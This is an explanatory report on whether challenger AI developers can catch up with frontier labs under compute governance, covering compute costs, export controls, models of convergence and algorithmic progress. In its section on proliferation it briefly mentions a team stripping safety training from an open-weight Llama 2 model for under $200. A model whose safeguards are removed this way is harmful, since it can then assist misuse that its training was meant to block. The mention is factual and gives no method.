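# Can new developers catch up with frontier AI labs when governments control computing power?

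## What catching up means and how governments control computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies develop models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, and the strongest models take vast amounts of computing power to build and run. The few leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because their best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Their challengers range from young start-ups to some of the richest companies in the world. Since 2022, governments have increasingly restricted who may buy the chips that provide this computing power and attached legal duties to the largest projects. Researchers call such rules compute governance. Whether a challenger can still catch up under these rules depends partly on what "catching up" means, because people use the term for at least four different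 achievements, each with different computing requirements.

### What developers use compute for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. The scarce part is the AI chip, a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure mixed collections in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips from the American company Nvidia that would have the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading developers, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic about 1.2 million, and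 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about 600,000.

Researchers measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 of them per second at its peak, though real training runs get well under half of that. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At 30 per cent of peak speed, a run of that size would take one H100 more than 10,000 years, or 100,000 H100s about forty days.

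Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs, and inference. In experiments, they run small trials, test new methods, generate artificial training data, and train entire models that they never release. The final training run then produces the model they do release. It starts with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and continues with post-training, which refines the result. Inference, also called serving, is running the released model to answer users, and each answer takes a little more compute.

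The final training run attracts most of the attention but takes a minority of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that it took about 10 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The estimates are 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the actual operations is probably higher. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

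Followers may be able to skip many of the experiments because published papers, industry gossip and simply knowing that something works narrow the search. If so, they should put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction, but that Z.ai divides its compute much more like OpenAI. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds generally.

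The most direct shortcut is distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges taken from Anthropic's model Claude. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself improve the best models, as Bengio and colleagues point out. But it can quickly spread their capabilities to other developers, even when the teacher's owner keeps the model private.

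A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. People often confuse open-weight models with open-source ones, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay complains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. An open-source release would also include enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system.

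### Four things "catching up" can mean

The least demanding meaning of catching up is reaching a capability that the leader had some months ago. The number of months is the challenger's lag. Nearly everything favours the challenger, because someone has already shown that the capability is possible, a teacher model exists, and the compute for a given result gets cheaper every year. People usually mean this kind of lag when they say that one company is so many months "behind" another.

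Matching the leader's current model is harder, because the leader keeps improving it. A challenger could reproduce every advance six months late for a decade and never match the model the leader has at the time.

A developer that overtakes the leader loses the advantages of following. It has nobody ahead to imitate and no stronger model to distill, and it has to pay for its own experiments.

Serving a model to many users is a separate achievement from building a good one, because a company can have an excellent model but lack the hardware to sell it. After training ends, the company needs chips for as long as it serves customers, and more customers require more chips.

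In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a very large model that clearly reached a level the leaders had reached earlier. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists a score of 1668 for K3 on GDPval-AA, a rating of professional work, compared with 1600 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 1494 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Moonshot took these scores from an outside evaluator. K3 also beat the two earlier American models on most of the other tests in the announcement.

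K3 had not caught up with their newest models. Claude Fable 5 scored 1760 on the same rating and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1748, and Moonshot AI wrote that K3 still trailed both overall. K3 did come first on some individual tests, including a web search test where it scored 91.2, against 90.4 for Sol and 88.0 for Fable 5. These results are weak evidence that K3 has overtaken either model, and Moonshot didn't claim that it had. It acknowledged a noticeable gap in user experience. The comparison may also slightly favor K3, because in at least one test, requests that Fable 5 refused under Anthropic's usage policy went to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

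Moonshot had the most trouble with running K3 for its users. Within days of the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had pushed its GPUs close to their limit, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Many users also found K3 slower than the American alternatives. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that K3 had cut the gap between Chinese and American models to weeks, but that Moonshot would still need to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve it to millions of people.

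Moonshot's way around the shortage was to promise to release K3's weights to everyone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that an open release lets other companies host the model on computing capacity they have already built. These hosts have to be substantial businesses, because Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run K3. Outside hosting gets the model to more users, but it does not directly give Moonshot more chips for its next round of experiments.

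### Why governments can control compute at all

A government that wants to influence AI could try to regulate data, algorithms or researchers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they rate it against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
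|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI projects are detectable because they use so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields, so most of them show up in satellite images. But a regulator cannot tell from these images whether the computers inside are training a model or running a bank's accounts, so it also needs reports from the owner.

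Computing power is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and two people cannot use the same processing time at once. But anyone can easily copy a method once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also easy to count and have published specifications, so governments can set limits on quantity and inspectors can check them, while there is no comparable measure of a researcher's skill.

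The supply chain may matter most. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, summarising their work, reports that each product on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. It also estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, so a government can regulate them without restricting phones and laptops.

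All this applies most to the largest projects, and it applies less over time. Bengio and colleagues judge that distillation and methods for spreading one training run over several sites have already made many projects less dependent on big central clusters. Better algorithms also reduce how much compute developers need. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months.

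### Four kinds of rule

Export controls ban the sale of advanced chips and the machines that make them to certain countries, or require sellers to get a licence. Compute thresholds impose duties, such as safety testing and reporting, on developers of any model whose training run uses more than a set amount of computing power. Compute caps ban training runs above a set size. Rules on use let a company keep its chips but regulate what it does with them, for example by limiting how much computing power it may use to develop stronger models.

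The United States has applied export controls on AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended them to computing power that companies headquartered in China rent from data centres in other countries, a change that National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as new ground for the regulations. The European Union has a regulatory threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 American order, since repealed, set one at 10^26. BlueDot gives the example of a cap set by a treaty that prohibits training above a certain size, and Sastry and colleagues discuss a hardware cap that would physically limit how many chips can work together.

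These rules affect different parts of a developer's work. Thresholds and caps usually count the FLOP in a single training run, so they largely don't restrict experiments or serving customers. Export controls limit the total number of chips a developer can get, so experiments, training and serving customers all have to draw on the same supply.

### Entrenchment and spread

Many critics of compute governance fear that it will lock in the present leaders. One prominent proposal would require a licence for using very large amounts of AI compute. Sastry and colleagues record the objections that a licence can keep competitors out, concentrate power and invite regulatory capture, in which companies bend the regulator to their own advantage. Incumbents have a head start because they already have chips and lawyers. BlueDot warns that more extreme measures, such as a government-controlled chip reserve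 or a single national project, could leave very advanced AI in the hands of a few. Compute is not yet that concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, so in principle a challenger with money could bid for plenty of compute if the rules allowed it.

The opposite fear is that, without control, dangerous capabilities will reach everyone too soon. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period", the short time between a leading developer finding that its newest model can, for example, break into computer systems and many groups with less money being able to build a model that does the same. Falling costs help leaders build stronger models, but they also let more people build models with the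 old capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Releasing a model's weights openly makes the spread irreversible, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Safety training can also be removed cheaply, as one team showed by stripping it from Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200.

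A longer lag between the leading developers and those catching up gives governments and the leaders time to prepare, for instance by using the stronger model to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. It also gives the leaders longer without serious competition. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether anyone can use the time to prepare. Heim and Pilz doubt that defenders could do so in every field, because biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Some specialised biological models also need so little compute that controls on large clusters would not delay them.

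Sastry and colleagues propose several safeguards against the harm that compute governance could do, including exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls periodically. The exemption would spare universities and people with games consoles, but it would do little for a challenger, which must use a very large amount of compute before it can hope to match the leaders.

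## Why cheaper computing helps leaders as well as followers

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year because chips do more calculations per dollar and developers find methods that need fewer calculations. Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A developer that uses the same physical compute as last year, with methods three times as efficient, has tripled its effective compute.

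Falling computing costs should help both challengers and leaders. A challenger no longer has to pay what the leader paid, but the leader can use the same cheaper chips and better methods to build a stronger AI system. Two groups of researchers have modelled this race mathematically. One expects the biggest spenders to stay ahead, while the other expects their advantage to shrink until it hardly matters.

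### The access effect and the performance effect

The case for lasting leadership comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start with the amount of money, i, that a developer spends on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations, b, the money buys, so b = h(i). The efficiency of the developer's methods determines how much performance, p, those operations produce, so p = a(b). Putting the steps together gives:

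p = a(h(i))

Pilz and colleagues cite studies that found the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The compute needed to classify images to a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, such as solving a coding problem. As compute increases, performance tends to improve smoothly, while capabilities can appear suddenly.

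On a graph of performance against spending, each improvement in efficiency moves the curve left and up. The leftward shift is called the access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it. The upward shift is the performance effect, which means every developer can get a better model for the same budget.

Pilz and colleagues describe three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor trying to build the best model in the world, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can build a model with a certain new ability. After a round of efficiency improvements, the large investor can. After another round the company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor has reached much higher performance, and the order of the three developers hasn't changed.

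This example assumes that nobody increases their spending, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In fact, the leaders have increased their spending much faster than anyone else, which widens the gap, and they are still doing so. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

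Leaders also keep some improvements secret. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods can reach other companies through leaks, independent discovery or employees who change jobs, but this takes time. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which probably gives their teams cheaper and earlier access than outside customers get. However, assuming that everyone must train their own model overstates the leaders' advantage, because a small developer can skip most of the training cost if a leader releases its model's weights.

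The leader's advantage shrinks when performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget could barely improve on them. Usefulness can also hit a ceiling. If a voice-controlled device only recognises a fixed set of commands, understanding rare words better doesn't make it more useful. In both cases the leader stops gaining while everyone else keeps getting closer. Steeply diminishing returns have much the same effect.

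Even then, Pilz and colleagues think a leader might keep its customers, for example by building its model into software they already use. A tiny performance advantage may also be worth a great deal in direct contests such as financial trading or lawsuits.

Their curves are only conceptual. They show the order in which developers reach a capability, but not how long each waits or whether the leader's extra performance is still large enough to matter.

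### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on the curve and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the best models in the world with "meek" models, which a developer trains on a budget that never rises above $1,000. Their measure was loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lower is better. They took the relation between loss, L, and training compute in FLOP, C, from an earlier study of how models improve with size:

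L = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The exponent, −0.155, determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above 1.7, and halving that portion takes roughly 90 times the compute.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson then assumed that:

- hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year;
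- better methods multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year;
- the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year, while the meek developer's spending stays the same.

The last figure comes from the largest training runs, which grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Dividing 5 by the hardware gain of 1.4 leaves 3.57 for spending. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 times a year and the leader's by about 14 times. If both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP, the gap between their losses after t years is:

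gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 0.85 is the loss above the floor that both have at the start. The formula gives these results:

| Years from the start | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first the leader pulls away. Later it is so close to the floor that its enormous spending hardly lowers its loss, while the meek developer still has room to improve. The gap peaks at what Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the inflection point:

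T = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

Years are counted from when the meek budget was enough to train one of the best models, which for $1,000 was 2017. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. An older study put the exponent at 0.057. With that value, returns diminish more slowly and the peak comes after about a decade.

The paper's own evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were closing in on the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. But a low price for users doesn't mean the model was cheap to train. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, though they called the data inconclusive. This is better evidence that people with little money will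 be able to use strong models than that they will be able to train them.

They also had doubts about the formula, which describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, and on text written by other models. Neither method is necessarily limited to the level of human writing, so the floor of 1.7 may not apply. A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. In competitive games, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep increasing its lead, because it can look for situations that its opponent has never met.

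### The answer depends on the measure

The three authors and their colleagues took up these doubts a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They again compared a leader whose spending grows with a developer whose spending is fixed, but looked at measures other than loss. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two eventually falls to zero, however much faster the leader's compute grows, and "mighty" otherwise.

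They proved that every measure with an upper limit is meek, as long as more compute never lowers the score. Both developers approach the same limit, so the difference between them vanishes. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (this result needs a further condition about smooth growth). Raising compute from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP would increase that double logarithm by only about 0.7. Most unbounded measures that people care about grow faster, so the leader keeps its advantage on them forever, provided its compute also keeps growing faster than the follower's.

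However, a bounded measure of performance often has an unbounded counterpart. Suppose that a task consists of many independent steps and a model fails at 1 per cent of them. It can then complete a task of about 69 steps half of the time. If its error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, it can complete about 690 steps at the same success rate. Its accuracy per step, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, has risen by less than one percentage point, but the tasks it can handle are ten times longer.

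Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with task lengths from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They imagine a developer that matches GPT-4 in March 2023 and never increases its spending. Their figures include METR's early estimate that the length of tasks AI models can manage doubles every seven months. On these figures, the developer would succeed at about 97 per cent of one-hour tasks ten years later. The leader would succeed at nearly all of them, less than three percentage points more, but would also manage tasks about 200 times as long.

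Whether a challenger can catch up on a fixed budget depends on what the model is for. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so the much stronger programs on large computers add nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues expect some capabilities to spread widely and others to stay with the richest developers. They conclude that for bounded capabilities, such as beating humans at chess, restricting a rival's compute only delays it, as long as the rival still gets better hardware and methods. For unbounded capabilities, the restriction can keep the rival behind indefinitely.

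Their result concerns the very long run, and a business or government may not be able to wait that long. It also leaves out rewards that go only to the best model. If a customer gives its whole contract to the highest-scoring model, a developer that leads by 0.01 wins it as surely as one that leads by 10.

### Who gains from better methods

Both models start by assuming that everyone benefits equally from algorithmic progress. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote *Meek Models*, has since worked on two studies that complicate this assumption.

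Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide differences in scores into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, efficiency specific to one company, and a remainder specific to each model.

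Among the top models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best score in the data, corrected for guessing, rose from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between these models, enough to account for the entire improvement. Progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, which is substantial but far smaller than the growth in compute itself.

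Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among smaller models, some companies needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. The compute major developers needed to score 15 per cent, a low score, fell 50-fold, and company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to the fall. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile, the luckiest or best designed, were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

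These numbers fit the model of Pilz and colleagues well. The cost of modest performance has fallen sharply, which is the access effect, and the developers with the most compute lead at the frontier. But a poor company couldn't necessarily achieve the 61-fold difference just by being clever. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a stronger teacher model as part of a company's "secret sauce", so some of the efficiency of small models may depend on another company's large model.

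The frontier result is also uncertain because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute behind GPT-4.5. The data include an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 40 times the 10^26 that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. If that estimate is too high, the study overstates compute's contribution to the last step in frontier progress. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without estimates from that source and still found compute to be the main driver. They left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. When they added the ten in their data, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute.

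Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found another reason why leaders may benefit more in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removing well-known improvements one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of ten at small scale, whereas an earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

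Much of the missing progress seemed to come from methods that save more compute as training runs grow. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the size of a large 2023 training run, they calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, accounted for 88 per cent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

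In a very small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a decade. On this account, a university group and a frontier developer can use the same published methods and get very different benefits from them.

The evidence for this is weaker than the precise numbers make it seem. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from tiny experiments to very large training runs. How gains depend on scale could change over that range. The researchers also didn't run experiments on better training data, which Ho thinks may explain a large part of recent progress.

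*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the effect of data as well as training methods. Patel and Han combined published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on every combination. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Together the gains came to only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate, as would be expected if many improvements help only in larger training runs.

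The data result is more encouraging for challengers than the Transformer result, because anyone could download the text collections that Patel and Han used. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more, because a large model has enough capacity to absorb poor text along with the good. But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so this is still a guess about frontier models.

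If methods favour large training runs, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips has less than a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues show that this doesn't preserve the leader's advantage on bounded measures, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. Followers do take longer to catch up, though.

### How many months a compute gap is worth

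A simple formula turns a gap in compute into a lag. Suppose that a challenger has 1/R of the leader's compute, that performance depends only on effective compute, and that the challenger's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. It has to grow R-fold to reach the leader's present level, which takes:

lag = ln R / ln G years

For a challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute, R = 10. If its spending grows as fast as the leader's, the rates in *Meek Models* give G = 14 and a lag of ln 10 / ln 14 = 0.87 years, or about 10 months. If its spending is frozen, it gains only from cheaper hardware and better methods, so G is 3.9 and the lag is about 20 months. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, and the rates come from older estimates.

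Because the formula uses logarithms, even very large differences in compute mean fairly short delays. At G = 14, a challenger with a hundredth of the leader's compute is about 21 months behind, twice as far behind as one with a tenth. An individual with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute and a frozen budget would need almost seven years to reach the leader's present level.

If both companies grow at the same rate, the lag stays at 10 months. If the challenger's spending is frozen, it reaches the leader's present level after 20 months, but by then the leader has about 86 times the challenger's compute instead of 10 times, and the lag grows by almost six months a year. A rule that removes 90% of a challenger's chips once and then lets it grow normally would therefore harm the challenger less in the long run than a rule that stops it from growing.

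This also explains how both models can be right. After ten years, the meek developer in *Meek Models* is at a level that the leader passed almost five years earlier, and this time lag is still growing. Yet the gap in loss is less than half its peak, because the leader's last five years of spending reduced its loss so little. Using newer rates for hardware and spending, Fogelson and colleagues similarly find that a developer with a fixed budget follows the leader's path at about 55 per cent of the leader's speed.

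A general slowdown would also lengthen the lag. If the leader's spending stopped growing too, G would be 3.9 for both companies, and a tenfold difference in compute would mean a lag of 20 months instead of 10. The challenger would be no weaker relative to the leader, but both would take longer to make the same progress.

Newer estimates leave the growth of physical compute about where it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts it at about fivefold a year for the largest training runs. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain, and several recent estimates are higher than 2.8:

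- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 times a year for open models, from the falling price of running them after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5 times a year, from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, with results from 1 to 50 times for different families of models.
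- Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is about 10 times a year, including progress in post-training, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely reveal how much compute they used. Tests also become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. And some of the statistical methods assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which the results of Mertens and colleagues contradict.

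Putting these rates into the formula, with hardware still improving by 1.4 times a year and the leader's physical compute growing fivefold, gives the following lags for a challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Challenger's spending keeps pace | Challenger's spending is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 27 months |
| 2.8 times (older estimate) | 10 months | 20 months |
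| 6 times | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 50 times | 5 months | 7 months |

Faster progress in methods most helps the challenger whose spending is frozen, because its only other source of growth is cheaper hardware. Freezing its spending more than doubles the wait if methods improve 2-fold a year, but adds less than two months if they improve 50-fold a year.

Followers may also improve faster than leaders. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model already has. Distillation and the other advantages of following could make catch-up progress faster. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell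 by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of about 60 a year.

Those figures are uncertain. The results for individual levels ranged from about 2 times a year to almost 30,000 times, and some rested on only two or three record-setting models. Critics told Scher that newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests. Reasoning models also shift some computing from training to use, so their training compute understates the total computing needed for a given result. Scher expected a lower rate for the following year, about 20 times, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

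At 20 times a year, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about six months if its spending kept pace, and in about eight months if its spending stayed flat.

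## What it costs to enter at the frontier

A gap in compute can be expressed as a lag in months only if the challenger can pay for the compute it does use. The price of a calculation has fallen for decades, but the number of calculations a competitive developer needs has grown faster, so the cost of entry has risen.

### The record run and the old result

In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated what the largest models had cost to develop. They projected that the biggest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held, which would shut out all but the best-funded organisations. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive run on record through July 2026. That cost has roughly doubled every year since GPT-4 in 2023, rising about tenfold to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the $1 billion mark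 is probably one or two doublings away. But the database may miss undisclosed runs that cost more.

Repeating an old result has become much cheaper over the same period. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, projected that rising costs would leave only a few companies at the frontier, while the cost of training a model at any fixed level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

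CNAS projected a thousandfold fall in cost over five years, which is about fourfold a year, or 45-fold between March 2024 and December 2026. At that rate, a result that cost $100 million in early 2024 would now cost a little over $2 million. Nobody has measured the fall directly, but recent estimates of progress in methods range from about 3 to 10 times a year, which alone would have cut the cost between 20-fold and 560-fold over the same period. The projection therefore looks reasonable and possibly too cautious, although it also assumed that hardware would get cheaper, and chip rents rose in 2026.

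### Where the money goes

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of competing. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. According to AIGazine, which summarises Epoch AI's estimates, about $400 million of that went to the final training of GPT-4.5 and $80 million to the final training of other released models. Serving users cost $2 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for basic research, experiments and models that OpenAI never released.

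Experiments cost so much because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Developers therefore have to test promising ideas in increasingly large models, and many fail. If each test uses 1 per cent of the compute of the final run, 900 tests use nine times as much compute as the final run, as do nine full-sized models that turn out badly.

MiniMax spent 23 per cent of its research compute budget on final runs, but this is only weak evidence that followers need fewer tests. Denain and Wu point out that much of that share comes from one family of video models, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training costs, the share drops to about 12 per cent. That figure is too low, because they could not also remove the spending on Hailuo's experiments from the total.

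Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is a more recent and more reliable source on what a leading lab spends. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to free access, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Revenue of $16.29 billion more than covered the cost of serving users, and research was the main cause of the operating loss.

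Compute also outweighs salaries. It made up 57 to 70 per cent of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Awesome Capital (2026) republished. Cottier and colleagues found a larger role for staff in earlier models, with 29 to 49 per cent of development costs going to research staff, 47 to 67 per cent to hardware and 2 to 6 per cent to energy. Good researchers are still expensive. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

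### Chip rents rose in 2026

A new entrant will probably rent its first chips, and until recently rental prices were falling. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reported that the price of renting an H100 had fallen from $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50 by late 2025.

Then demand for AI agents, which use far more computing than chatbots, pushed rents back up. The price of one-year H100 contracts had risen 40 per cent by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. From January to October, rents rose 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Posted prices rose less for older chips than for newer ones. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median for chips of the H100's era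 went from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group went from $2.12 to $5.45. The mix of chips and sellers in each group changes from month to month, so part of that rise may not be a true price increase.

New chips still do more work per dollar than old ones. From October 2026, the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so it costs about $3.70 an hour per H100-equivalent. That is less than Nebius charged for an H100 but more than an H100 typically cost to rent a year earlier, so a unit of compute rented at posted prices got more expensive in 2026.

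### Why efficiency hasn't reduced the bill

In early 2025, after DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips. An essay for Epoch AI made the rebound argument that they would buy more. If better methods halve the cost of an AI service, total spending falls by a quarter when customers use 1.5 times as much, but rises by half when they use three times as much.

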